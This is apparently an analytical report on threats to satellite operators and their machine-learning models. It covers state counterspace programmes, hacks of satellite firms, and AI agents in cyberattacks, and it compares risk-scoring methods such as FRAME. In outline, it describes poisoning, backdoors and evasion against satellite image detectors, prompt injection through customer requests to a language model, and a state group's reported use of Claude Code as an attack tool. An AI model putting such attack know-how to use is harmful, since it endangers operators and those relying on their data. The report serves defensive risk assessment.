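The Secure World Foundation, an American organisation that promotes the peaceful use of space, publishes an annual survey of counterspace capabilities. Its *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) covers 13 countries and five kinds of capability: satellites that approach other satellites, missiles launched from Earth, electronic warfare, directed energy such as lasers, and cyber operations. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, discussed the subject with the survey's editors in May, in *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026).

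The table combines their accounts with Via Satellite's reporting on the war with Iran. The dates of the first anti-satellite tests come from Victoria Samson, one of the editors, who gave them at the CSIS event.

| Country | First test | Recent activity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1959 | Flew satellites close to three Chinese ones; used space capabilities in operations in Venezuela and Iran; awarded contracts for space-based interceptors |
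| Russia | 1963 | Released objects in orbit and manoeuvred around them; moved satellites into the orbital plane of a commercial radar satellite |
| China | 2007 | Docked two satellites repeatedly and probably refuelled one |
| India | 2019 | Developing a spaceplane and interested in "bodyguard" satellites |
| Iran | None | Sent false navigation signals to Starlink terminals; ran phishing campaigns and other cyber operations |
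| Israel | None | Bombed a space research centre in Tehran |
| France and Germany | None | Interested in bodyguard satellites and in lasers that would interfere with satellites without destroying them |
| North Korea | None | Changed its policy to allow military use of space |

The survey also includes Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Japan wants bodyguard satellites, and the United Kingdom has practised close manoeuvres in orbit with the United States.

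American intelligence expects worse weapons. Altman (2026), in *U.S. Intel Warns China's Space-Based Directed Energy Weapons Could Soon Threaten Satellites*, reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency warns China could use directed energy weapons in orbit by the end of the decade. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, China probably also wants weapons that can reach satellites 36,000 kilometres up. David (2026), in *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*, reports that Russia is working on a nuclear device that could suddenly disable or degrade thousands of satellites belonging to many countries.

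These comparisons are little help in predicting who would attack a model, because none of the five categories is about machine learning. Israel and the United Kingdom have never tested an anti-satellite weapon, but both have skilled intelligence services and strong AI research, so they could probably attack a model more effectively than India, which has tested one.

Iran's interference with Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, comes closest to deceiving an automated system. During protests in January 2026, Iran broadcast false GPS signals. Starlink terminals need their own location to find the satellites, so many of them stopped working. SpaceX soon fixed the problem, and *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) describes the interruption as brief. Iran deceived the terminals to disable them, and it neither used nor needed a machine learning model to do so. A model that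 relies on GPS positions would have the same weakness.

Russia's manoeuvres near a Finnish company's satellite may be a threat to image analysis. RUSI's *Checkmate?* (2026) reports that in late May, four Russian military satellites moved into the same orbital plane as ICEYE-X36, which takes radar pictures for the Ukrainian armed forces. Clayton Swope of CSIS thinks the move was meant as a threat, because it takes a lot of fuel and an ordinary satellite would have no reason to do it. He also wondered whether the Russian satellites might use radar to interfere with ICEYE's. If they did, any model searching those pictures for vehicles would receive corrupted input. The possibility of interference is speculation, because nobody outside Russia has said publicly what the satellites can do.

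American officials have their own reason to mislead a model. Kari Bingen, who directs the CSIS space security project, said that the Chinese company MizarVision combines satellite pictures with artificial intelligence in a way that helps target American forces. She argued that no military would let enemy aircraft fly over a battlefield unopposed, and that the United States is now asking why it should let satellites do so. She added that the response needn't involve destroying the satellites. Fooling the company's models would be one option, though Bingen didn't suggest it.

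### What the public record leaves out

Pavur and Martinovic found a Western bias in English-language sources in 2020, and it persists. They thought it reasonable to assume that the United States and Europe had interests and means similar to those of the countries Western governments accuse. The case of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines secretly owned by the CIA and West German intelligence, supports that assumption.

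Samson explained at the CSIS event that much of what outsiders know about manoeuvres in orbit comes from the American government and from American companies that track satellites. The companies talk readily about Russian and Chinese satellites but say very little about American ones. The Secure World Foundation includes the United States in its survey to compare American activity with that of other countries, but *Space Threat Assessment 2025* (Swope, Bingen and colleagues, 2025) covers only foreign weapons.

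Israel is another example. Via Satellite attributes several operations against space companies in the 2026 war to Iran, some of them through groups that pose as independent hackers, but has found no public evidence of Israeli cyber operations against Iran's space sector. Israel may not have carried out any, or its agencies may not have publicized them. Comparing the two countries by their known cyber operations would suggest that Iran is more capable, which is unlikely.

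### What holds states back

States can destroy satellites, but Samson and Brett find that the combatants in current wars have so far used only counterspace methods that don't. One reason is that destroying a satellite creates debris that could hit anyone's satellites, so a country that plans to use space has a strong interest in not adding to it. Anti-satellite tests by the United States, Russia, China and India have created 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, and 2,773 of them are still in orbit.

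That interest varies from state to state. *Resilience as a Response to Russian Threats in Space*, from the German research institute SWP, predicts that Western militaries will depend more and more on satellites while Russia's space industry struggles. Swope likewise worries more about Russia than China, because China has invested so much in space that it would suffer badly from a war there, while Russia has less to lose.

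Attacking a model creates no debris, so fear of debris does not discourage it. A state's own dependence on satellites also matters less, because poisoning a rival's private training data puts none of the state's own satellites at risk. The state might harm itself by poisoning a public collection that its own scientists also use. It could tell them which images to avoid, but one of them might reveal the attack.

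Fear of escalation applies more widely. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in treaties not to interfere with the satellites each used to check the other's compliance. Both also used satellites to watch for nuclear attack, so blinding one of those satellites could have looked like the start of a nuclear war. Secretly corrupting a model that helps detect missile launches could be even more dangerous. If the victim discovered the tampering during a crisis, it would have to guess whether the other side was spying or about to strike.

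Swope thinks this fear is fading. As countries jam and spoof satellite signals without serious consequences, they try a little more each time, and he doubts that the satellites that matter for nuclear weapons are still clearly off limits. CSIS's *Extending the Battlespace to Space* similarly argues that recent wars are making attacks on space systems seem normal. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) quotes Samson saying that jamming is increasing even outside armed conflicts.

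The restraint most relevant to attacks on models is that a state could lose valuable secret access. A state that has spent two years getting into a rival's training system can read the rival's plans for as long as it stays hidden. Each picture it alters makes it more likely that someone will notice and cut off its access. An intelligence agency would usually rather keep reading, while a military might prefer to wait for a war before attacking, as Russia did with Viasat.

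Secrecy also makes it hard to deter anyone with such an attack. Defense Daily's *CSIS Suggests Deterrence Value of Disclosing More U.S. Counterspace Systems* (2025) reports an argument that the United States should reveal some of its counterspace capabilities, because a weapon can't deter an opponent who doesn't know about it. This makes sense for a jammer, which still works after it is revealed, but a state that revealed a backdoor in a rival's model would lose the backdoor within days.

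### How the agencies most at risk are responding

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates American spy satellites, has good reason to expect attacks from other states. *The real space war is being fought in cyberspace* (Erwin, 2025) quotes Christopher Scolese, then the NRO's director, as saying at a 2025 conference, "My number one concern is cyber." He ranked hackers above missiles and lasers.

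That October the NRO set up a space cyber programme to coordinate this work across the agency. The NRO also held an exercise called Moonshine Guardian with Space Delta 26, a Space Force unit (Via Satellite, 2025). By November 2026 it had a Cyber Protection Office with a budget of $250 million, according to *NRO Official Details New Cyber Office With $250M Budget* (Waterman, 2026). That is 25 times what RAND expects a leading state-sponsored group to spend on one operation, but the office has to stop every operation, and such groups can run many a year.

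The NRO also has models to protect. Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says* reports that the agency increasingly uses AI models to check new satellites after launch, combine data from different sources and decide what satellites should photograph. The last use would be a tempting target, because a state that could make the model stop selecting a particular valley wouldn't need to hide anything there.

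The agency has built a GPU cluster to test its models, though ordinary tests could still miss a backdoor. In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm, began a programme called SABER to train a team that attacks military AI systems as an enemy would.

Commercial operators are improving their defences too. Viasat now uses Argo, an AI-assisted product from Atalanta, to demonstrate that its network is resilient, according to the Associated Press's *AI-Assisted Tool Helped Secure Satellite Communication System After 2022 Russian Hacking* (2026). The 2022 attackers needed only one badly configured device to get in, and software is good at the tedious work of checking thousands of devices for such mistakes. Detecting whether a state has already altered a model is much harder, because the operator may not have an untouched copy to compare it with.

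## Do these kinds of attacker stay separate, and are AI tools narrowing the gaps?

Hacktivists, criminals and states work for one another and sometimes use one another's names, although the six tiers list them separately. The Ukrainian group that attacked a Russian satellite company kept quiet for two years and let people blame Russian mercenaries.

### The attack on Dozor-Teleport

Dozor-Teleport provides satellite communications to Russia's defence ministry, ships of its Northern Fleet and its security service, the FSB. In June 2023 hackers damaged its customers' terminals and knocked its network offline for more than ten hours, according to CPS-VO's *Russian Satellite Telecom Dozor Allegedly Hit by Hackers*.

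A Telegram channel called "Richard W" claimed the attack for the Wagner Group, the mercenary company that had just mutinied against the Russian government. The attackers leaked 700 documents and images, and a researcher at SentinelLabs judged the break-in genuine, SC Media reported. Dozor's director confirmed the attack and said the hackers had compromised the company's cloud provider and full recovery could take weeks.

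CPS-VO accepted the claim and described the hackers in its summary as aligned with Wagner, but others were suspicious. Via Satellite (2025) reports that the channel was only a day old at the time of the attack, and that no other Wagner account repeated its claim. Oleg Shakirov, a Russian cyber expert, pointed out that Wagner had no record of such attacks and no longer had a motive, because the mutiny had already failed. He suspected "Ukrainian false flag trolling". An analyst at the security company Group-IB suspected the Ukrainian Cyber Alliance, a hacktivist group.

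In August 2025 Andriy Baranovych, one of the group's founders, admitted that the group had carried out the attack and deliberately made it look like Wagner's work. He called the attack payback for Viasat. dev.ua's *Ukrainian hackers have claimed responsibility for the high-profile hack* (2025) reports that Baranovych also uses the name Sean Townsend. Under that name he had told reporters in 2023 that Dozor might need weeks to recover, so they were quoting someone behind the attack as a commentator on it.

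The group offered no new evidence, and its figure of more than 3,000 disabled ground stations is unconfirmed. The admission is still believable, because Baranovych posted a link to the then-unknown "Richard W" channel on 29 June 2023, the day of the attack, and because, according to Via Satellite, the group has never claimed an operation it had no part in.

The group had wanted to strike during the mutiny, but Dozor went down five days after the mutiny failed, too late to help the mutineers. The attack on Viasat, by contrast, came on the day of the invasion, when Ukraine most needed its communications. Via Satellite's review of 2025 incorrectly dates the Dozor attack to the mutiny itself.

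It's also unclear whether this was a hacktivist attack or a military one. Baranovych said the armed forces sometimes suggest ideas for targets the group has already worked on. Poirier, who wrote the Via Satellite article, thinks the group probably carried out the hack alone but as a subcontractor. She also sees signs that the group and the military disagreed over publicity, because hacktivists need to advertise their successes while armies usually prefer silence.

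Other Ukrainian operations mix soldiers and volunteers more openly. United24 Media reports that a military cyber unit and two volunteer intelligence groups spied on Gonets, a Russian low-orbit communications system, between 2023 and 2025.

Hacktivists who work with an army might wait years to boast about breaking a satellite operator's model, or never mention it. If all hacktivists worked alone, the lack of such boasts would be stronger evidence that none has tried.

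### Mobir and Handala

During the 2026 war with Iran, two groups that researchers link to the Iranian state claimed attacks on space companies. Mobir claimed to have attacked the Emirati companies Space42, Bayanat, Yahsat and Thuraya. The list exaggerates the number of targets, since Bayanat and Yahsat merged in 2024 to form Space42, and Thuraya was already part of Yahsat. A Telegram channel called Cyberban News, which presents itself as a news agency, announced the attack and threatened companies that cooperate with Israel.

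Handala claimed to have breached the personal data of Lockheed Martin's employees in Israel and sent them text messages telling them to leave the country. The table shows what Via Satellite and Bernstein report about these claims, along with a separate claim against Lockheed by APT33, the group that sent fake conference invitations.

| Group | Date in 2026 | Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
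| Mobir | 5 March | Deleted more than 500 terabytes from Space42 and its related companies | A screen recording of files being deleted at Space42; nothing that confirms the amount |
| Mobir | 5 March | Disrupted the same companies' systems and intercepted communications | Photos of contracts and system designs, which don't show either |
| Mobir | 4 April | Broke into the UAE Space Agency's websites, databases, email and security cameras | Unclear whether it happened |
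| Mobir | 6 April | Disrupted the network of the Saudi-based operator Arabsat | No details, and unclear whether it happened |
| Handala | 26 March | Breached Lockheed employees' data and threatened them | The group's own account |
| APT33 | By June | Stole 375 terabytes from Lockheed | The group's own account |

Only the deletion at Space42 has much support. Mobir's figure of 500 terabytes is possible, because an intruder can delete data without copying it first. APT33's figure of 375 terabytes is harder to believe. Copying that much data at a steady gigabit per second would take about five weeks, and Lockheed would have had to miss the transfer the whole time.

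The evidence for the groups' links to the state is also uneven. The security company FalconFeeds says that Mobir and Cyberban News are tied to the Revolutionary Guards, and that Mobir does the hacking while Cyberban publicises it. Via Satellite and Bernstein link Handala to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security without giving their evidence. Mobir's choice of targets suits Iranian policy, but volunteers who supported Iran might have chosen the same ones. If the reported links are right, two rival parts of the Iranian state claimed attacks on Lockheed in the same war, so even proof that Iran was responsible wouldn't show who gave the order or why.

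Handala also published names and photos of people it said worked for Unit 9900, which handles geospatial intelligence for the Israeli military. People in such a unit analyse satellite pictures, so although none of this was an attack on a model, a list of their names would help anyone who wanted to bribe or threaten an insider.

### Why an attack doesn't reveal its motive

A state can use a front group to attack without using its own name. In December 2023, a cyberattack took down the whole network of Kyivstar, a mobile phone company with more than 24 million Ukrainian customers. A supposed hacktivist group called Solntsepek claimed responsibility, but CFR's *Targeting of Ukrainian telecommunications operator Kyivstar* (2023) associates the group with Sandworm, a Russian hacking unit. Anyone who believed Solntsepek was a hacktivist group would have blamed activists for an attack that probably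 served a military purpose.

A company with a motive but no hackers can hire some, and they may not know why it wants a particular file. When an attacker buys access instead, whoever broke in may not know or share the buyer's purpose. Suppose a broker steals a password from an image-analysis company and sells it to a gang, which copies the training pictures and sells them to a foreign army. Investigators may find traces of the broker, who only wanted a quick sale. The army never touched the network, though it was the one that wanted to learn what the company's detector tends to miss. North Korea's remote workers are also hard to classify, because each of them can be an employee, a fraudster and a spy at the same time.

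A model's errors can give a clue to who attacked it that a wiped server doesn't. If a backdoor makes a detector miss one navy's ships, that navy is the obvious suspect. But someone else could plant the same backdoor to frame that navy, or to make the navy's rival distrust its own satellites.

Shakirov's doubts about Wagner show that outsiders can sometimes see through a false claim quickly. The evidence in that case included a new Telegram channel, leaked files and a badly timed attack. Someone who secretly poisoned a dataset would have no reason to leave any of these, so an operator would do better to ask who could have reached the data than to guess who might have wanted to change it.

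### What AI agents add

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan and carry out a task with little supervision. Security teams use agents to break into their own organisations' networks and find the weak points. In 2026 attackers adopted the same tools.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). AI agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from failed attempts at once and cost little to run. But in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published in November, the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The agents are also easy to detect because they are noisy, though later ones may be stealthier.

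ARTEX received more attention than any other tool. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that ARTEX's developers released it openly in July and that attackers were misusing it within weeks. It was gone from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but a count to late November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which had first appeared after the removal. Although some belonged to researchers, removing the tool didn't end its use.

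On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-driven campaigns against several kinds of critical infrastructure since at least October. The warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), describes agents that handle everything from scouting a network to stealing its data, often by exploiting several small configuration mistakes together. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) traces the term to an executive order.) The FBI named no culprits and no satellite operators. It advised particular care with customer portals, cloud systems and links to suppliers, all of which satellite operators commonly have.

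The NCSC has since become more worried. On 1 December it reported, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on a test in which two AI models solved the hardest practice network at the UK's AI Security Institute, although nobody had planted a flaw in it for them to find (KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026)). The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". The December report concerned the best models' performance in a test, whereas the November assessment described the tools attackers were using. If attackers get models that good, the November finding that they were exploiting no new weaknesses may soon be out of date.

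### Flaws in space software

People who wanted to fix spacecraft software have already used AI to find serious flaws in it. The security company AISLE used an AI analyser to find one in CryptoLib, which protects communications between NASA spacecraft and the ground. AISLE's *Command Injection in NASA CryptoLib (CVE-2025-59534)* says the flaw had gone unnoticed for three years and that the company helped deliver a fix in four days.

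The company's researchers warned that hackers could have taken control of many missions, including NASA's Mars rovers, according to *NASA spacecraft were vulnerable to hacking for 3 years and nobody knew*. But Primetimer reports that an attacker would first have needed an operator's credentials.

The second flaw was the missing login in NASA's browser-based control console. Benchmark.pl's *NASA załatała lukę w narzędziu do łączności z sondami. Pomogła AI* (2026) reports that the security company Cycode found it with help from AI. A person could have found it without much trouble, but an AI agent can search for a long time without anyone being paid to do it.

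Neither flaw was in a machine learning model, but either could have helped an intruder reach one, because someone who can command a spacecraft can often replace its software. According to Via Satellite's review of 2025, there were no known cases in the space sector of malware that relied on AI while it ran. Norm Laudermilch, Vantor's security chief, said in June 2026 that AI had made it easier to become an attacker and had made attacks larger and more complex, but Bernstein's article doesn't link any particular attack on a space company to an AI agent.

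### Do agents make weak attackers strong?

AI agents narrow the gap in skill more than the other gaps. With an agent, a lone hacker can now search an operator's network about as thoroughly as a hired professional. An agent could also supply the knowledge of machine learning that a small terrorist cell lacks. It could train a substitute ship detector on public images, design a pattern that fools it, and write thousands of believable false labels for a public map. Each step is ordinary programming, though no public report describes anyone doing this to a satellite model.

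The agent can't lay the pattern on the ground or show whether it fooled the real detector. It also doesn't give a hobbyist the satellites that a state can use to test a disguise.

Attackers also need radio equipment. An agent can work out when a satellite will pass overhead and prepare a signal, but it needs an antenna to send it. Stolen credentials for a rented ground station would give it access to one, and FBI investigators have seen agents use new credentials as soon as they find them. Cheap hacking on the ground may therefore give some attackers a radio link they could never have built.

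Trusted access is harder to get. An agent can write a convincing job application or a deceptive email, but it can't make an engineer disloyal. It also lacks inside information, such as which pictures an operator will use for the next round of training or who checks the labels. Stolen documents, such as those taken from ESA, might supply some of that information, and an agent can read hundreds of gigabytes of manuals much faster than a gang can.

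Noise is a particular drawback for attacks on models. An intruder who only wants to encrypt files may not care if an AI agent sets off alarms on the last day of the intrusion, but someone who wants to poison training data has to remain unnoticed until the operator has trained a model on it, and perhaps for years afterwards. A burst of thousands of login attempts could make the operator check the data the intruder had changed.

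Strong attackers gain from agents too. The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes a report by Anthropic that a state-sponsored group turned the company's programming agent, Claude Code, into an autonomous attack tool. A state with a hundred skilled hackers can use agents to attack many more operators at once, and it still has its own satellites, suppliers and spies. Agents will probably bring lone hackers closer to criminal gangs in capability, but neither much closer to the most capable states.

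AI tools also leave attackers' aims mostly unchanged. The NCSC's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but not to fundamentally change their goals. A hacktivist with an AI agent still wants publicity, and flooding a website is still an easier way to get it than corrupting a cloud filter. A thief who wants to copy a model has more to gain from these tools, because searching takes so little effort that it becomes worthwhile to check every small operator for a badly protected copy.

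### The same tools in defence

Defenders can search software for flaws before attackers do, as AISLE and Cycode did with NASA's, and Viasat already uses an AI-assisted product to test its network. But finding a flaw is only useful if the operator can fix it. At a June 2026 webinar reported by Bernstein, Poirier said that operators can't patch everything on a satellite, so they should start with the flaws that are most critical and most likely to attract attackers. Laudermilch said at the same event that, given attackers' current tools, prevention can no longer be the top priority. He thinks new AI models will find previously unknown flaws so cheaply that the focus is shifting to detecting and containing intruders.

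Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argues that attackers will at first gain more from AI than defenders (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker whose agent makes a mistake can usually try again, but a defensive agent that mistakes a controller for an intruder could lock the controller out during the few minutes when a low-orbit satellite is in range.

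The FBI nevertheless wants some defences to run automatically, such as cancelling a stolen password or disconnecting an infected computer, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. This is much narrower than letting an AI agent run a network's defence. A satellite operator could automate these responses for office computers and cloud storage while requiring a person to approve anything that affects the spacecraft.

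AI tools inside a company also give attackers a new target. The FBI warns that an email, invoice or customer request can contain hidden instructions that trick an AI tool into doing something its owner never authorised. For instance, a satellite company might use a language model to read customers' requests for pictures and add them to the schedule. Anyone able to send a request could then try to manipulate the model, without an antenna or any inside help. The FBI advises companies to require a person's approval before such tools can change records or settings.

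## How do motives change the risk, and what should be defended first?

Operators can't afford every defence, so they have to compare attackers who want different things. One way is to estimate what each attacker is likely to cost in a year and add up the results:

risk = the sum, over all attackers, of (chance of an attempt × chance of success × loss from a success)

The operator needs a separate entry for each method an attacker might try, but has to avoid counting the same attack twice. For example, if a state bribes an employee, the attack could be counted under both states and insiders.

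### Where motive enters the sum

Motive most obviously affects how likely someone is to attempt an attack. A competitor has nothing to gain from breaking a university's cloud filter, even if the university protects it poorly.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on motive, because attackers have different goals. A hacktivist may need only one embarrassing mistake by a ship detector, while a smuggler needs the detector to miss the same ship on every voyage.

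Motive also affects the loss. A thief who copies a model leaves the original working, so the owner may lose sales but keeps its service. An attacker who wants to stay hidden may do less damage each day but for longer, which can raise or lower the total loss. A hidden flaw that costs $1,000 a day for 300 days does $300,000 of damage, while an obvious failure that costs $50,000 a day does $100,000 if the operator fixes it in two days.

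The table applies the formula to an imaginary company that sells counts of ships in ports. All the figures are made up.

| Attacker and aim | Chance of an attempt in a year | Chance of success | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists who want to break the detector publicly | 20% | 1% | $500,000 | $1,000 |
| Competitor that wants a copy of the model | 5% | 40% | $1 million | $20,000 |
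| Insider with a grudge who poisons the training data | 0.5% | 50% | $4 million | $10,000 |
| State that poisons the data to hide its ships | 2% | 30% | $5 million | $30,000 |

The hacktivists are the most likely to attack, but they add the least to the total of $61,000. Checks on the training data would save the company $20,000 a year if they halved the insider's and the state's chances of success. Limits on customers' queries would save $10,000 if they halved the competitor's chance. If a war made the state three times as likely to attack, its share would rise from $30,000 to $90,000, even with no change in the company's software.

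The result also depends on whose losses the company includes. The company might lose a $5 million contract over a missed warship, but a navy that relied on its ship count could lose a ship and its crew.

Nobody has good figures for the chance of an attempt, since Peled and colleagues know of no confirmed attack on a satellite model. Risk scores for machine learning therefore tend to measure how easy an attack would be and how much harm it would do.

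### How FRAME scores an attack

*FRAME* begins with a questionnaire for the owner of a system. The owner chooses one attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and judges how easily that person could alter the training data, see the model's outputs or place an object in front of a sensor. The owner then rates how bad each kind of harm would be. A language model rewords the questions to suit the system, so the owner doesn't need to be an expert in attacks on machine learning.

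The software turns the answers into numbers between 0 and 1. For each attack on its list, it multiplies the numbers for all the conditions the attack requires, so an attack with many conditions usually gets a low result. It does this separately for digital and physical attacks. It then takes logarithms and rescales the results so that the easiest attack on the list scores 1 and the hardest 0.

Next it multiplies this feasibility by a success rate, which a language model extracted from published experiments on similar models. The developers checked 50 of the extracted records by hand and found an average accuracy of 0.8. The rates may also be too high for real attacks, because researchers can usually test and adjust their attacks in ways an outsider can't.

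The last steps combine the digital and physical versions and add the harm:

likelihood = 1 − (1 − digital likelihood) × (1 − physical likelihood)

score = 10 × likelihood × impact, up to a maximum of 10

Suppose the digital version of an attack has a feasibility of 0.8 and a success rate of 0.9, which gives a likelihood of 0.72. The physical version has 0.3 and 0.5, which gives 0.15. The combined likelihood is about 0.76, and with an impact of 0.9 the attack scores 6.9.

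This likelihood applies to an attacker who has already decided to attack. The owner considers motive only when choosing the attacker at the start, and no later step estimates whether that attacker would attack. An owner could complete the questionnaire once for each attacker, but would still have to estimate the chance of an attempt separately.

The developers tried the method on six systems, including a model that schedules a satellite's beams. For that model, they chose an attacker who had infected a group of customers' devices. Evasion scored highest, at 7.39, and the other four attacks in the top five scored between 6.0 and 6.4. Three specialists gave this ranking 10 out of 10 for accuracy, and the average for all six systems was 9. But the specialists had seen the scores before judging them, so their agreement means that the rankings looked sensible to them, not that the rankings would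 predict real attacks.

### The satellite version

Shigol and colleagues adapted the method by adding three sets of weights and research on attacks in space. A higher weight means the model is easier for an attacker to reach.

| What the weight describes | Weights |
|---|---|
| Where the model runs | User segment 1.0, ground segment 0.7, payload 0.4, bus 0.1 |
| Orbit | Low 1.0, medium 0.8, geostationary 0.7 |
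| Owner | Private or research 0.8, commercial 0.5, government 0.2 |

Low orbit has the highest weight of the three orbits because satellites there often use standard parts and have short lives, so their builders spend less on protecting each one. Governments have the lowest weight among owners because of their strict certification, stronger controls and active monitoring.

The researchers then scored five uses of machine learning, each taken from a different published study. For each use, the table gives the average scores for the five highest-ranked attacks, grouped by what the attack damages. A dash means that none of the five attacks was of that kind.

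| Use of machine learning | Integrity | Availability | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding jammers in low orbit | 6.97 | 6.45 | – |
| Shaping beams on a geostationary satellite | 9.03 | 8.64 | 8.73 |
| Allocating frequencies and beams | 8.93 | – | – |
| Detecting unusual radio traffic | 8.34 | – | 8.41 |
| Detecting faults from telemetry | 7.23 | 6.26 | 6.36 |

The most common threat was a form of poisoning in which the attacker sees only the model's decisions and uses them to refine the attack. It ranked among the top five threats in four cases, with an average score of 8.42. A similar form of evasion appeared in two cases and averaged 7.99. These averages are hard to compare because they cover different cases. For the model that detects unusual radio traffic, evasion as a whole scored higher than poisoning (8.65 versus 7.40).

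Some of the paper's conclusions don't match its scores. The summary describes anti-jamming and fault detection as especially vulnerable, but they have the two lowest integrity scores in the table. The text also describes the frequency-allocation model as running on the payload, while a chart labels it as ground-based. This discrepancy matters because the method gives the payload a weight of 0.4 and the ground segment 0.7.

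### Do the weights change anything?

Shigol and colleagues call their weights heuristic, meaning rough judgements for comparison, and don't explain how the weights enter the final score. The obvious method would be to multiply each attack's feasibility by the weights, but the rescaling would then cancel them out almost completely. For example, three attacks with feasibilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 score 1, 0.5 and 0 after logarithms and rescaling. Multiplying all three feasibilities by a weight of 0.1 leaves those scores unchanged.

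The weights must have had some other effect, because the scores changed when the researchers lowered the geostationary weight to 0.4 in one test and raised it to 0.9 in another. Attacks on integrity still ranked highest in both tests, which the researchers took as support for their choice of weights.

This is weak support because a satellite's orbit is the same for every attack on it, so changing the orbit's weight is unlikely to change which attack ranks first. It would be more useful to know whether different weights change which satellite an operator should protect first. The researchers recommend expert surveys to set the weights more precisely.

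### When motive reverses the ranking

Multiplying the three weights gives a rough index of how easy a model is to reach. This index is only an illustration, and FRAME does not calculate it.

A university's ground-based model for a satellite in low orbit scores 0.8 × 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.56. A government model on the payload of a geostationary satellite scores 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056. By this index the university's model is ten times as exposed, and it would need protection first if attempts on both were equally likely and equally damaging.

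The ranking reverses if attempts on the government's model are more than ten times as likely as attempts on the university's. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will attack the university's model in a given year and a 12.5% chance that someone will attack the government's. Multiplying each chance by that model's index gives 0.0056 for the university and 0.0070 for the government. These results aren't real probabilities, because the weights aren't, but they show how much the ranking depends on the likelihood of an attempt, which FRAME leaves out.

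The losses are unlikely to be equal either. If a successful attack cost the university $200,000 and the government $20 million, the government would face the greater risk unless attempts on the university were more than ten times as likely.

No single ratio applies to every attacker, though. A hobbyist might be able to reach the university's training data but have no way into the government satellite, so the gap is much wider than tenfold. For a state with an agent at the satellite's manufacturer, the gap could be narrower. The university may be right to worry about hobbyists and the government about spies, even if both use the same kind of model.

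### Scores that include motive

The Aerospace Corporation's *Notional Risk Scores* include motive in the likelihood of an attack, along with the attacker's capability and the difficulty of the method. Experts placed each method on a grid of likelihood and impact, which gives a score from 1 to 25. Scores of 10 or below count as low risk, and scores of 20 or above count as high.

The same attack gets up to three scores, depending on how important the satellite is. Military and intelligence satellites score highest, on the assumption that attackers are more motivated to target them. Shigol and colleagues instead give government satellites a lower risk weight because they are better protected. Both adjustments are plausible, since stronger motives make an attempt more likely and better protection makes it less likely to succeed.

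| Attack | Military and intelligence | Civil and commercial | Academic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying recorded commands | 25 | 24 | 21 |
| Jamming | 24 | 21 | 17 |
| Compromising the ground system | 24 | 21 | 17 |
| Feeding false data to sensors | 21 | 17 | 12 |
| Poisoning training data to avoid detection | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| Poisoning training data | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| Camouflage and decoys | 11 | 5 | 5 |

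Poisoning scores much lower here than in the work of Shigol and colleagues, mainly because they compare it with other attacks that involve machine learning. Poisoning can be the most serious of those attacks and still matter less than an unprotected command link.

These scores depend on judgement too. *Towards Principled Risk Scores for Space Cyber Risk Management* (Ear, Bailey and Xu, 2024) applies the method to Terra, the NASA satellite that intruders reportedly gained the ability to command in 2008. In its example, a hypothetical analyst decides which attacks are relevant, how critical each part is and how capable the attacker is. After assuming the attacker is a highly capable state, the analyst raises the likelihood of a compromised ground system from 4 to 5 out of 5.

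The researchers say the resulting defences would have blocked the routes the real intruders seem to have used, though they already knew those routes when they chose the example. Tampering with the satellite's sensor data was rated a medium risk, a level the analyst had decided to tolerate. Any model later trained on that data would have had no protection against the tampering.

Risk can also change within a single orbit. *Temporal Risk on Satellites* (Liu and Sun, 2026) proposes separate risk scores for different periods of a mission. In its example, an attacker sends traffic through a satellite to keep its radio busy and drain the battery. In sunlight the solar panels can usually replace the lost energy, but in the Earth's shadow the satellite depends on its battery. An attacker who overloaded an onboard model could also do so while the satellite was in shadow.

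Liu and Sun let the difficulty and the damage vary over time but treat the attacker's motive as constant. That is reasonable for one orbit but not for a mission lasting years. Russia attacked Viasat on the morning it invaded Ukraine, and a satellite that photographs a quiet border becomes a much better target when troops gather there. The Aerospace Corporation tells users to adjust its scores for geopolitical developments, which would cover such changes.

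In the same framework, Liu and Sun describe attackers who hide by imitating radiation faults or acting during maintenance. They make this skill a minimum requirement only for large organised teams and states. Insiders might also be good at it, since they know when maintenance will happen and what an ordinary fault looks like.

### Does motive predict the method?

Shigol and colleagues link poisoning to competitors and evasion to states, but their list of attackers includes stealthy poisoning among the methods states use. The scores can't resolve this inconsistency because they measure feasibility and harm, not who chose which attack.

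What an attacker wants to happen after the attack is a better guide to the risk than the type of attacker, because one attacker can have several aims. States, for example, attack to spy, deceive or disable.

| What the attacker wants | Attack that fits | Who might want it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's abilities | Extraction through queries, or theft of the file | Competitors, states, criminals with a buyer |
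| One object to go unseen | Evasion, or a backdoor if the attacker has access | Smugglers, armed groups, states |
| A model that slowly gets worse | Poisoning | Insiders with a grudge, competitors, states |
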